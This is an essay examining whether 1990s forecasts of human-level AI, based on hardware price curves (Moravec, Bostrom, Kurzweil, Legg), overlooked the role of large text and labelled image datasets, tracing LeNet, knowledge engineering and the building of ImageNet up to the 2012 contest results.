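# Internet-scale text and large labelled datasets as a precondition of deep learning that 1990s hardware forecasts left out

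## The hardware argument and the part data plays in deep learning

Deep learning is the method behind most of today's artificial intelligence, from programs that sort photographs to chatbots. Engineers set up a neural network, a long formula with many adjustable numbers, rather than writing out rules for the task. They then run a procedure that adjusts those numbers until the formula gives good answers on a stock of examples, called the training data. Image recognition began to improve rapidly with training on millions of photographs that people had labelled with the right answer, and language models have needed trillions of words of text.

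In the 1990s nobody had collections of that size. Several writers nonetheless predicted when human-level AI would arrive by extrapolating the price of computing. Their forecast, the hardware argument, was that human-level AI would arrive soon after affordable computers matched the brain's estimated processing power. The calculation did not include training data. It is unclear whether this omission was an error, because people later used those same affordable computers to store and share the photographs and write the text.

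### Reading a date off a price curve

Forecasters who made the hardware argument estimated how many operations per second the brain performs. They then plotted how much computing a dollar buys and extended the curve to find the year in which matching the brain's computing power would become affordable. They assumed that the software would follow.

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) based his estimate of the brain's computing power on the retina, because robot vision programs already did a similar job. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, roughly ten times a second, and a program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes about a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina,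 so Moravec estimated that matching it would take 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is a weak check, because there is no independent estimate of that fraction.

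Supercomputers of 1998 could do a few million MIPS and cost tens of millions of dollars. Moravec thought nobody would spend that much to imitate one person, so he focused on when a machine that could do it would cost about $1,000. Computer capacity had doubled every two years after World War II, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months by the late 1990s. On that trend, home computers would reach 100 million MIPS before 2030.

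Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power rose over the years. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls a figure of 10^12 operations per second in the 1970s, from counting switching events. In the 1980s he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons and got 10^13, and he later scaled by volume instead and got 10^14. Anders Sandberg, in a comment published with Moravec's 1998 essay, counted signals between columns of cortex and got 10^16. A hundredfold error in the brain estimate is under seven doublings, so if computing power doubles every year, the error moves the forecast date by less than seven years. Exponential growth in computing power limits the effect of such errors, but it does not limit the effect of misjudging an ingredient that grows for other reasons.

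In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom put the human brain's computing power at between 10^14 and 10^17 operations per second. He got the upper figure by multiplying 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal. This assumes that every signal counts, and Bostrom thought the brain highly redundant, so he took Moravec's estimate of 10^14 as the lower figure. The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 managed 1.5 × 10^12, about six doublings short of the lower figure and sixteen short of the upper one. With doubling times of 12 to 18 months, Bostrom expected the best machine in the world to reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024. AI researchers might have to wait up to a decade longer for access to such a machine.

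Both writers gave reasons for the fourth step. Moravec called computer power "the pacing factor for AI" and cited the field's history. He argued that AI had stagnated from 1960 to 1990, while the machines available to its programs stayed at about 1 MIPS, and that robots began to drive across country as that power rose to 500 MIPS by 1998. Bostrom expected neuroscience to work out the brain's learning rules and initial wiring in about fifteen years, though he called this a wild guess. As for data, Moravec agreed with a critic that intelligence would need terabytes of accumulated knowledge, and Bostrom expected cameras and microphones to supply the input. Another commenter on Moravec's essay, the physicist Włodzisław Duch, objected that speed was only one necessary condition and that the structure of the program was another.

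In a postscript of October 2005, Bostrom noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second, exceeding the lower estimate, and that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. This is mild evidence against the fourth step, but it does not show what was missing. Bostrom had also allowed for a delay before AI researchers gained access to such machines.

### How a network learns

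Some tasks are hard to program by hand. Hinton, Srivastava and Swersky point out in their online course *Neural Networks for Machine Learning* that nobody knows how to write down the steps by which a person recognises an object from a new angle in a cluttered scene, and that even if somebody did, the program might be horrendously complicated. Learning from examples avoids the need to write those steps down. A small example from 1989 shows all the parts of this approach.

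*Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (Le Cun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) describes a network built at AT&T Bell Laboratories to read the digits of zip codes. The US Postal Service and its contractors supplied the digit images, cut from addresses on real mail passing through Buffalo, New York. The researchers shrank each image to a grid of 16 by 16 points, which gave the network 256 brightness values as input. The network had ten outputs, one for each digit, and several layers of simple units between input and output. Each unit multiplied the numbers it received by weights, added the results and passed on the sum after squeezing it into a fixed range. The weights are the network's parameters, which training adjusts, and this network had 2,578 of them.

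Before training, the network's outputs are meaningless. The researchers show it a 7 and compare its outputs with the correct ones, which are +1 for 7 and −1 for the other nine digits. The average squared difference is the loss, a measure of the model's error. Back-propagation then works backwards from the output, layer by layer, to calculate in which direction a small change to each parameter would reduce the loss. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* traces the key formula to the chain rule of school calculus. The researchers then move each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss and repeat the process with the next digit.

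Le Cun and colleagues trained their network on 9,840 digits, 7,291 of them handwritten and the rest printed. Thirty passes through the set took about three days on a Sun workstation. The network then misread 1.1% of the training digits and 3.4% of 2,707 digits that were not in the training set.

The second percentage matters more, because a network with enough parameters can memorise its examples. The researchers wrote that a fully connected network would have had far too many parameters to generalise correctly. So they built in some knowledge of shapes by making one small feature detector scan the whole image, reusing the same weights everywhere, which let 98,442 connections share those 2,578 parameters. The small dataset led them to use a small network, and this limited how much use they could have made of a faster computer.

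Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, whereas the brain estimates above are rates. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per connection for each example shown, two to compute the output and four to compute the corrections. The digit reader had 98,442 connections and was shown examples 295,200 times, so its training took about 1.7 × 10^11 operations. A computer running at Moravec's figure for the brain would finish that in about two thousandths of a second, and further training would then require other data.

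### Labels, and text that needs none

Each of those digits needed a label, the right answer attached by a person. Labelling takes human time for every example, and people make mistakes. Le Cun and colleagues traced about a quarter of the network's test errors to mislabelled digits. Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, who helped develop back-propagation, noted in his 2015 lecture slides, *Introduction to Deep Learning & Deep Belief Nets*, that back-propagation requires labelled data and that almost all data is unlabelled. He added that people have 10^14 synapses and live for about 10^9 seconds. That is 100,000 synapses for every second of life, far more than the number of answers a teacher could give in that time.

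Language models can learn from text that nobody has labelled. Software first cuts the text into tokens, the units the model reads, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. The model receives the opening of a passage and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The right answer is the token the writer actually used. The loss for that step is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, which is 1.39 for a probability of one quarter, 0.69 for one half, and zero for one. Back-propagation adjusts the parameters as before, and the model moves one token along. This first and largest stage of training a language model is called pretraining.

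Hinton's slides describe an early relative of next-token prediction, a 2014 translation network that produced its output word by word and, during training, received the correct preceding words as input. It still needed sentences paired with translations that people had made. Next-token prediction can train on ordinary prose without translations because each token is the correct answer to be predicted from the tokens before it. A billion tokens of text therefore provide nearly a billion training examples.

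Next-token prediction still needs text that people have written and that exists in a form a computer can read. Labelling photographs also takes human effort, but somebody organises that work for the sake of machine learning, while most writers of text had no such purpose in mind.

### Hinton's diagnosis

By the 1990s most machine-learning researchers had given up on back-propagation. In *Introduction to Deep Learning & Deep Belief Nets* Hinton said that everyone had drawn the wrong conclusions about why it failed. He gave four reasons for its weakness in 1986: the labelled datasets were thousands of times too small, the computers were millions of times too slow, researchers started the parameters at badly chosen values, and they picked the wrong squashing function for the units.

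Hinton had offered a milder version of this argument a few years before. In a later lecture of the online course *Neural Networks for Machine Learning*, he, Srivastava and colleagues attributed the failures of the 1990s to computers that were thousands of times too slow, labelled datasets that were hundreds of times too small, and networks that were too small and badly initialised.

These are round numbers from lecture slides, with no calculation behind them, and the man who presented them had a stake in the method's reputation, but they are not absurd. The Toronto network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs, about 120 times the number of digits Le Cun and colleagues had.

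The shortages of data and computing are also connected in a way that Hinton did not spell out. Training compute grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of examples, so using a thousand times more data, with a network a thousand times larger to absorb it, takes a million times more computing. That is about the ratio in the 2015 slides. The earlier pair of figures also fits loosely, since a hundred times a hundred is ten thousand. On this reading, the shortage of computing was larger partly because it already included the shortage of data.

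### Two answers and two tests

Hinton listed data separately from computing, but that does not show it was a separate cause, because the datasets may have grown as a result of computers getting cheaper. If data was an independent precondition, deep learning needed something that growth in computing power would not have supplied by itself, and the forecasters missed a real requirement. If data was a by-product of cheaper computing, storage and networks, they could leave it out as safely as somebody predicting the spread of the motor car could leave out petrol stations.

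If more computing power would have been enough with the datasets of the 1990s, then large datasets were not a precondition of deep learning, and the forecasters were right to leave them out. If it would not have been enough, the next question is whether cheaper hardware alone would have led to the larger datasets. If so, the data was a by-product of cheaper hardware rather than an independent precondition. The answer may differ for labelled photographs and for text.

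Histories of how people made the image and text collections help show whether cheap hardware would have produced the data. So do statistics comparing the growth of data and computing, and fields where computers became cheap but data stayed scarce. Experiments that vary the amount of training data help show whether computing alone would have been enough, as do scaling laws and the few fields where programs learned without human examples. Scaling laws are fitted formulas that give loss as a function of model size, data or training compute.

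## What forecasters and researchers wrote about data before 2006

The writings of 1990s forecasters should show whether they missed the need for data. These forecasters seldom used the phrase "training data" but wrote about knowledge, sensory input, recorded speech and the world's literature, so those are the terms to look for.

Texts from before 2006 can show what people expected, but they can't show why data later became plentiful, because a forecaster could overlook data as easily if it was a by-product of cheap computers as if it was an independent precondition. Several forecasters did name data as a requirement and give a reason for expecting it to arrive, and we can compare their claims with what happened.

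### Hanson's question to Moravec

Moravec's 1998 essay argued that AI programs improve as fast as researchers get access to faster machines. Robin Hanson objected to its choice of evidence in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998). Moravec drew his examples from chess, image analysis, speech recognition and handwriting recognition. Hanson wrote that many AI researchers had long avoided these fields because they thought slow processors limited progress there. They had instead chosen fields where they thought progress depended on how much a program knew, and they attributed slow progress in those fields to the large amount of knowledge that people still had to encode. If they were right, Moravec's evidence came from the fields where faster computers help most and was a poor guide to progress in the others.

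Moravec replied the same day. He thought that Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and John McCarthy, three founders of AI, had made a giant mistake in trying to get full intelligence from the conscious surface of human thought. He wrote that most intuition is unconscious and requires "Teraops as well as Terabytes of accumulated knowledge", meaning trillions of operations per second and trillions of bytes of knowledge. Five days later Hanson asked whether Moravec granted that the link he drew between hardware and progress might not hold for the work of acquiring those terabytes.

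In 1998, Hanson asked Moravec, the leading hardware forecaster, whether data was an independent precondition. Moravec conceded part of the point. He wrote that other bottlenecks would emerge if a few researchers were suddenly given 100 teraops, his own estimate of the brain's computing power. But he still thought that computing power determined the pace of progress under the conditions of the time. He added that bigger AI systems would soon be appropriate, and that perfecting them would take far more experimentation and "data gathering" than anyone had yet done.

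He also thought the data would be gathered by a commercial robotics industry, which he hoped would start soon and eventually outgrow the information industry of the day. Ordinary computers deal with people all the time, so their makers can leave the hard parts of a problem to the user, including getting data from the physical world. Robots would have no user to do this, so the companies that sold them would have to solve those problems themselves, and every small improvement would earn them money.

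Moravec therefore expected data to come from a robotics industry that did not yet exist and that needed more than cheaper processors. This part of the forecast turned out badly, since robotics remained short of training data for decades. Language models learned instead from text that people had written, much of it on the ordinary computers that Moravec had set aside. He thought a person at the keyboard saved the computer from having to collect data, and he did not consider that what the person typed might itself be useful as data.

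A few days later Moravec wrote down a small model of his position to answer another of Hanson's challenges. Hanson had asked why not fire most AI researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest, if computing power determines the rate of progress. Moravec assumed that a researcher and a workstation each cost $100,000 a year, that the workstation starts at 100 MIPS, that full AI needs 100 million MIPS, and that the price of computing halves every year. With 1,000 researchers, AI arrives in year 20. If half are fired and the savings double the computing power of the others, it arrives in year 19. With 125 researchers, each with eight times the computing power, it could arrive in year 17, and with ten researchers, each using a $10 million machine, in year 14.

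Moravec did not believe the last case, because he thought ten people could not do enough trial and error in the time available. His model has two scarce inputs, processing power and attempts by researchers, and no term for data. Hanson replied that a complete model would also need the number of trials, the cost of each and how the number of trials depends on the number of researchers. He pointed out that if adding workers carried no penalty, the best plan would be to stop research at once and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough. Neither man mentioned that this plan would fail if AI also needed material that takes years to accumulate.

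Other commenters on the essay did leave data out. Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect at a networking company, estimated that adding less than $6,000 of reprogrammable chips to a good desktop computer could match Deep Blue. If such a machine could do more than play chess, he wrote, the hardware for human-level AI already existed and the rest was "merely" a small matter of programming. His quotation marks around "merely" show that he knew the programming was hard, but he listed no other requirement. David Villa suggested that if a $20 million machine came close to human intelligence, one costing $30 million or $40 million might exceed it and then improve itself. He did not mention what the machine would learn from.

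### Training examples and memory in Moravec's essay

Moravec himself described in his essay how programs were beginning to learn from examples. On a 1 MIPS machine, he wrote, the best vision programs were finely hand-crafted. At 100 MIPS, a program could weigh its input against many hypotheses with many parameters, which a learning procedure set better than an overburdened programmer could. For example, the good programs for reading printed text in the late 1980s ran at about 10 MIPS and used hand-built feature detectors for parts of letters. Once computers passed 100 MIPS, programs appeared that could learn an unusual typeface from samples, and the latest ones learned everything from samples.

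On this account, faster computers let programmers use many examples and also make those examples necessary for good results. Moravec expected the trend to continue. Big computers at the factory, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the processor inside a robot, would work through "large training sets" under careful human supervision, and the manufacturer would copy the result into every robot it sold. This is close to how companies now build and distribute AI models.

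His essay also describes how one training set of the period was collected. In 1992 a group at Carnegie Mellon University demonstrated Sphinx II, a program that transcribed continuous English speech from any speaker, with a vocabulary of several thousand words. Its word detectors were trained on hundreds of hours of speech from thousands of volunteers, a few minutes each, whom the group attracted with pizza and ice cream. The collection was cheap, but somebody had to think of it, recruit the speakers and record them, and a faster workstation would not have done that work.

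Moravec came closer still to the subject of data when he discussed memory, but he did not pursue it. He noted that the human genome contains a few billion bits, far too few to specify the connections of 100 billion neurons, so the brain must acquire most of its detailed structure by learning. He put the brain's storage at one byte for each of its 100 trillion synapses, or 100 terabytes. On those figures, the genome could account for less than a hundred-thousandth of what the synapses can hold, so nearly all of it would have to come from experience.

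He did not ask where a machine would get a comparable amount of experience. He observed instead that computers had always had about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS of speed, and estimated that the brain had the same ratio. A computer fast enough to match the brain would therefore also have enough memory. Bostrom used the same ratio to conclude that forecasts should track speed rather than memory. Both men considered the cost of storing what a mind knows, but neither estimated the cost of obtaining it, which can't be inferred from the price of storage.

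Moravec's phrase "terabytes of accumulated knowledge" nevertheless looks accurate in hindsight. An English word with its space takes about six bytes, so a trillion words fill about six terabytes, and language models have trained on trillions of words. Moravec did not say how he got the figure. If he took it from his estimate of the brain's storage, the agreement is partly luck, because the size of a memory is different from the number of examples needed to fill it usefully.

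### Bostrom's cameras and microphones

Bostrom asked more directly than Moravec what a learning machine would need. He wanted a machine to learn as a child does, by interacting with adults and objects around it. He wrote that, besides fast hardware and the right learning rules, such a machine requires an adequate initial architecture and "a rich flux of sensory input". He considered the sensory input already easy to provide. Video cameras, microphones and touch sensors would give the network a steady flow of information about the world, and robot limbs and a loudspeaker would let it act and answer.

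The initial architecture worried Bostrom more. If evolution had built a huge amount of specialised wiring into the human brain, engineers would have to discover all of it. He collected evidence that it had not. When experimenters rerouted visual signals into the part of a newborn ferret's brain that normally handles sound, that region became sensitive to visual features. People blind from an early age use their visual cortex to read Braille. Children often recover from damage to the cortex because other regions take over. He concluded that most of the information in the adult brain's specialised parts comes from self-organisation and perception, and only a little from the genes.

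This made the architecture look easier to build, but a network with less built in must learn more from its examples. Bostrom wrote several paragraphs about the architecture and two sentences about the input.

Bostrom's two sentences on data would have been enough if deep learning had needed only a large quantity of raw data about the world. Moravec estimated that the retina makes about a million detections ten times a second. At one byte per detection, an artificial eye would produce a terabyte in about 28 hours, and the 100 terabytes he attributed to the brain's synapses in under four months. A laboratory with a few cameras in 1998 could have generated more raw data than it could afford to store.

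Camera images come without the labels that supervised learning needs. Bostrom was aware of this difficulty, although he did not class it as a problem of data. Back-propagation needs an error for every output, and he wrote that it was unclear how real-world situations could provide such detailed feedback, except in certain well-defined tasks. He also thought the method scaled badly, since training time rose dramatically with the number of neurons, and he judged it suitable for networks of up to a few thousand neurons. He therefore looked to other learning rules, including Hebbian learning, which strengthens the connection between neurons that are active together and needs no labels. He expected that it would need help from learning by reward and perhaps from rules not yet discovered.

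Bostrom's dismissal of data as easy therefore depended on a learning rule that could make good use of unlabelled sights and sounds. He guessed that neuroscience would supply the rules by about 2012. He had seen why labelled examples for back-propagation would be hard to get, but he expected a better algorithm to make them unnecessary. The Toronto network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition used back-propagation, trained on images that people had already collected and labelled.

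Bostrom added four postscripts to his paper between 1998 and 2008, on new supercomputers, chip stacking, brain simulation and the meaning of his original claim. He did not return to sensory input in any of them. In the last, he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%.

### Knowledge entered by hand

The researchers whom Hanson had in mind did regard knowledge as the main obstacle, and they had been trying to overcome that obstacle since the 1960s. The inventor Ray Kurzweil describes their method in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). A "knowledge engineer" interviews an expert, such as a doctor, and writes down what the expert knows as statements in a computer language. A collection on diabetes would record that the pancreas produces insulin, that low insulin causes high blood sugar, that prolonged high blood sugar damages the retina, and so on through tens of thousands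 of linked items. A search program then derives conclusions from these statements.

The method had successes. MYCIN, a 1970s system for difficult cases of meningitis, contained rules such as one that combined seven facts about a patient and concluded that there was a 50% chance of a particular fungus. In a study in a leading medical journal, its diagnoses and treatment recommendations were at least as good as those of human doctors. Kurzweil reports that the industry built on such systems grew from $4 million in 1980 to billions of dollars by the late 1990s.

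An example from the same book shows why researchers thought that programs needed knowledge to handle language in particular. In 1963 Susumu Kuno's program at Harvard, one of the first for analysing sentences, could not choose a single meaning for "Time flies like an arrow." Grammar permits four readings: a remark about the speed of time, an order to time flies in the way an arrow would, an order to time only those flies that resemble arrows, and a report that insects called time flies are fond of an arrow. Choosing the first requires knowing that there are no time flies, that arrows do not time anything and that flies do not look like arrows. A faster computer would list the four readings sooner but would not supply that knowledge.

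Cyc was the most ambitious attempt to supply such knowledge. Bostrom describes it as a very large, encyclopedia-like store of facts and rules of thumb, with a program that draws inferences from them. A team of people had been entering the contents for more than a decade. Włodzisław Duch, commenting on Moravec's essay, listed building huge knowledge bases of this kind among the classical problems of AI that speed and memory might not solve. As a precedent, he cited Japan's Fifth Generation project, which had advertised how many logical inferences per second its machines would perform but, in his judgement, produced little.

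For these researchers, knowledge was a precondition independent of hardware, because people had to write down the facts one at a time and a faster computer did not make them write any faster. But they used "knowledge" to mean statements that somebody had already understood, sorted and put into logical form. Producing each statement therefore took much more work than producing a training example, since a volunteer who reads a sentence aloud for ice cream does not need to know any phonetics.

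The hardware forecasters rejected the hand-built approach for this reason. Bostrom called Cyc "spoon-fed" and said that it would hardly persuade sceptics that superintelligence might come soon, so he turned to methods that require less human input. Kurzweil called the hand-feeding an enormous bottleneck, but thought it a worse problem that experts generally do not know how they reach their decisions and so cannot dictate the rules. The rules also fail in cases that nobody thought of. Kurzweil quotes the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's list of exceptions to the rule that birds can fly, which runs from penguins to birds with their feet stuck in cement.

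Both camps were partly right. A capable program did need an enormous amount of what people know, and faster computers alone would not provide it, as the knowledge researchers argued, but the forecasters were also right that a team of typists would never supply it. Neither conclusion was enough to identify the source that language models eventually used, which was text that people had written for one another.

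### Kurzweil on teaching machines and letting them read

Kurzweil came closer to identifying that source than Moravec or Bostrom did. He also made the hardware argument, and expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain's computing capacity around 2020. But he warned that this capacity would not automatically produce human flexibility, because the machine's organisation and content mattered as much. He listed three resources that an intelligent machine requires: a set of formulas (learning and search methods), knowledge, and computation.

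Kurzweil had paid for training data at his speech recognition company, Kurzweil Applied Intelligence. Its programs found the patterns of speech and language for themselves, but the engineers had to provide many thousands of hours of recorded speech and millions of words of written text for them to learn from. He wrote that providing for a neural network's education is "usually the most strenuous engineering task required". The sentence appears in one of the best-known books of the hardware school, and it shows that at least one hardware forecaster in the 1990s had some idea of the part data would play.

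Kurzweil also noticed that some fields had plenty of data. He described investment programs that begin with a million random sets of trading rules, test each on past prices, keep the better ones, copy them with small random changes and repeat this for 100,000 generations. The method needs above all a large supply of examples, which finance had because every second of trading was available online. Stock exchanges had computerised for their own purposes and produced, as a by-product, a record from which a machine could learn. For speech, by contrast, his company had to provide the recordings.

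When he turned from his products to the future, though, he put the steps in an order that now looks odd. Engineers would first train a system to understand language and model knowledge. By the second decade of the twenty-first century, computers would be able to read and understand text on their own. "We can then have our computers read all of the world's literature", he wrote, along with magazines, scientific journals and other material. His chapter on knowledge gives the same order, with systems learning to model and understand language before they read and learn independently. He predicted that by 2029 they would have read everything available.

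Kurzweil, then, expected machines to study the world's books after they had learned to read, whereas language models learn language by predicting such text. If machines could understand language before studying the books, the amount of text would not affect the date at which they reach human level. But when machines learn language from text, that date depends partly on how much machine-readable text exists, so a forecaster has to ask how fast that amount is growing.

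Kurzweil's own speech recognisers already worked partly by learning patterns of language from millions of words that they did not understand in any ordinary sense. Going from millions of words to trillions takes about twenty doublings. At one doubling a year, the rate that Kurzweil and Moravec gave for computing, a collection of millions of words in 1999 would reach trillions in about 2019. There was no strong reason in 1999 to expect text to grow as fast as processing power, and "millions" is a loose starting point, but the calculation is simple and uses only figures from Kurzweil's book. In his prologue and his chapters on knowledge and hardware, Kurzweil gives dates for processing speed, memory and machines that can read, but treats the text as already available.

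He did see the web as the first source of knowledge for what he considered the great prize, a machine that could collect knowledge without a teacher and later draw on the wider world. He thought that neural networks and evolutionary methods essentially permitted this, but he was still thinking of a machine that looks for knowledge itself. Training a machine on a copy of the web is only a small step from that idea, but the important difference is that engineers can collect the pages before the machine can make sense of them.

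### Legg's second curve

These forecasters and researchers treated data very differently. Clemmensen and Villa ignored it, Bostrom dismissed it as easy, and the builders of knowledge bases considered its nearest equivalent the main obstacle. Moravec and Kurzweil fall in between because they described the labour of collecting examples for speech recognition but trusted that robots or reading machines would later collect their own. One could also assume that data will grow exponentially, as computing does.

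Shane Legg, a founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, says he took this position around 2001. In *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, a 2023 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Legg how he had come to predict human-level AI for the late 2020s long before the recent advances. Legg answered that Kurzweil's book had persuaded him to expect decades of exponential growth both in computing and in the amount of data that people and machines record.

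The rest of Legg's argument is about incentives. When computing and data are both abundant, an algorithm that can use more of them is more valuable, so people have a reason to look for one. A better algorithm raises the value of the data and the computers, which draws in investment. More computing also makes existing data more valuable, because its owner can use more of it. Legg concluded that somebody would probably discover such scalable algorithms. From the trends, he estimated that during the 2020s it should become possible to train a model on significantly more data than a person experiences in a lifetime, and he expected big things to start happening then.

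Of the forecasts here, Legg's best fits what happened later. Moravec used one curve, for computing power, while Legg added a second for data. The two curves were linked, because cheaper computing made data more worth collecting. Much of the data was a by-product of cheaper computing if that link was strong, but if it was weak, Legg's data curve was an extra assumption that happened to hold.

Legg recalled this reasoning more than twenty years later, after the method had succeeded, and people tend to remember the parts of an old argument that proved right. His predicted dates are better documented. Patel read out a 2011 blog post in which Legg kept his prediction for human-level AI unchanged, with a mean of 2028 and a most likely year of 2025, provided that nothing like a nuclear war intervened. Legg wrote that he was "once again" leaving it unchanged, so the prediction was older than the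 post, which itself came a year before the 2012 result in image recognition. But the lines Patel quoted give only the dates and do not mention data.

Legg also remembers Kurzweil's influence on him as simpler than it was. In the parts of the book that deal with knowledge and reading, Kurzweil projects growth in computing and memory but assigns no growth rate to data. A reader could easily infer from cheap memory that the world would fill with recorded information, and Legg may have done so. Patel recalled that Legg's 2008 thesis suggested measuring intelligence by a program's ability to fill in missing words in a text, a task close to the one language models now train on. Legg agreed that developments had been very much in line with the thesis. But he had proposed the task as a test, and a researcher can think that predicting text is a good sign of intelligence without expecting anyone to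 assemble trillions of words to teach a program to do it.

His threshold of more data than a person meets in a lifetime depends on what one counts. Somebody who heard or read three words a second, without sleeping, for the billion seconds that Hinton allows for a life would take in three billion words. A model trained on a trillion words has had more than 300 times as many. Counting what a person sees gives the opposite result. At ten million bytes a second, the rate assumed above for an artificial eye, a billion seconds of vision come to 10,000 terabytes, while ten trillion words of text fill about 60. By that measure, language models reached the abilities that impressed Legg in 2023 on much less data than a person gets through the eyes. Text is compact because people have already noticed things and put them into words. Bostrom's camera could record as much data as that text in about ten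 weeks, but its footage would lack this human selection and description.

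## How ImageNet was built and what it made possible

Photographs don't come with the human description that makes text so useful for training, so people have to label them. ImageNet is a collection of about 14 million photographs that people sorted into nearly 22,000 categories. The Toronto network AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet competition, which led most computer vision researchers to take up deep learning. The people who built ImageNet and AlexNet have described their work in detail, which helps in working out how much of it they owed to cheaper computing.

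### A list of things to photograph

Before leading the ImageNet project, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li made a smaller collection, Caltech 101, as a doctoral student at the California Institute of Technology. It contained about 9,000 images in 101 categories. According to Understanding AI, she found candidate images with Google's image search and checked them herself over a few months. Her programs recognised objects better after training on more varied images, and other researchers adopted the collection to compare their methods. It was still tiny, and Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues note in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) that researchers commonly trained on only 15 to 30 of its images per category.

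When Li started a new job at Princeton in January 2007, she decided to collect pictures of every kind of object that people commonly see. The vision scientist Irving Biederman had estimated that an average person recognises about 30,000 kinds, and Li first needed a list of them.

Li found WordNet through her office neighbour, the linguist Christiane Fellbaum, who had worked on it for twenty years (Schwarz, 2025, *In the hallways of Princeton, a fascination with the human mind*). WordNet is a database of more than 145,000 English words. The psychologist George Miller began it in 1985 because he thought the mind stores words in a network of related meanings. Each entry is a set of words with the same meaning, so the bank of a river and a bank that lends money have separate entries. The entries form a hierarchy, in which a husky is a kind of working dog, which is a kind of dog, and so on up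 to mammal. Li left out verbs, adjectives and intangible nouns such as "truth", which left about 22,000 categories.

Most of Fei-Fei Li's colleagues doubted that the collection would be worth the trouble, and one mentor told her she had taken the idea much too far. Olga Russakovsky, who worked on ImageNet as a graduate student, told Schwarz that prestige came from building models and that most people wondered why anyone would find a dataset intellectually interesting. People also doubted that the algorithms of the day could benefit from so many pictures, and for the first few years they were right.

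### Candidates from search engines and votes from people

To collect images for *ImageNet*, Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) sent the WordNet synonyms for each category to several image search engines. Each engine returned at most a few hundred to a thousand images per query, so the team varied the wording. For "whippet", which WordNet defines as a small dog of greyhound type, they also searched for "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound". They repeated the queries in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. After removing duplicates, they had more than 10,000 candidates per category on average, but only about one search result in ten matched the category.

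Software could do most of the earlier work, but picking out the good images required people, and Fei-Fei Li planned to hire Princeton undergraduates. In *Where have we been?* (2017), their slides on the project's history, Li and Jia Deng give the calculation that discouraged them. With 40,000 categories, 10,000 candidates in each and about three people checking every image, the job required 1.2 billion judgements. A person can make at most about two a second, so one person working without a break would need 600 million seconds, or 19 years. Understanding AI gives a similar estimate of more than 18 years for the student plan.

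Li and Deng next considered letting programs do part of the labelling. They decided against it because machine-made labels could only be as good as the best algorithms of the time, and they wanted a collection that better algorithms could learn from.

The solution was Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website launched a couple of years earlier where anybody could pay workers around the world to do small tasks. Between 2007 and 2010, 49,000 workers from 167 countries sorted pictures for ImageNet. This cut the estimated time to about two years, although the cost nearly exhausted Li's budget. The US National Science Foundation, Google, Intel, Microsoft and Yahoo gave the researchers grants.

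Each worker saw a batch of candidate images with a definition of the category and a link to Wikipedia, and marked the images that contained the object. Workers made mistakes and disagreed, especially about fine distinctions, so the team had several people judge each image. They first asked at least ten people to judge a sample from each category, and used the results to calculate how likely an image was to belong to the category given the votes it received. An image with two yes votes and no opposing votes was 97% likely to be correct for "cat", but only 83% likely for "Burmese cat". The team then collected votes on each remaining image until the probability passed a fixed threshold, which took more votes for Burmese cats than for cats.

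Deng and colleagues asked an independent group to check 80 categories sampled at each level of the hierarchy, and the workers had labelled 99.7% of the images correctly. Russakovsky and colleagues later checked 1,500 of the contest's test images and found five errors, or about 0.3%, the same error rate as in the first check. Neither check counted other objects in the images.

The team published ImageNet in 2009, in a paper that the conference accepted as a poster instead of a talk. The dataset then had 3.2 million images in 5,247 categories, and the team hoped to reach about 50 million images within two years. It never came near that number, and had 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories by August 2014.

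In 2008 other researchers had released TinyImages, a set of 80 million pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, which they had collected by sending the words in WordNet to search engines. Nobody had checked the pictures, and Deng and colleagues estimated that 10 to 25% were correct. A university group could already download tens of millions of pictures by 2008, but reliable labels were still scarce. To test how much the workers' checking helped, Deng and colleagues used a simple program that identifies what a new picture shows from the labels of the most similar pictures in a collection. It recognised 16 kinds of animal better with the checked images than with the raw search results. A more sophisticated version also did better with the whole collection than with 100 images per category.

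### Three contests on nearly the same data

To interest other researchers, Li's team turned part of the collection into an annual contest. Under the rules that ImageNet (2010) published, entrants trained their programs on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. A program could name up to five categories for each test photograph, so that it would not lose marks for naming a second object in the picture. The error rate is the share of test photographs for which none of the program's guesses matched the label.

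| Entry | Method | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 winner (NEC and partners) | hand-designed features and a support vector machine | 28.2% |
| 2011 winner (Xerox) | hand-designed features and support vector machines | 25.8% |
| 2012 winner (Toronto) | neural network | 16.4% |
| 2012 runner-up (Tokyo) | hand-designed features and linear classifiers | 26.2% |

In the older methods, researchers wrote programs that measured edges, textures and colours, and only the last step learned from examples. A standard choice for that step was a support vector machine, which finds the boundary that best separates two categories.

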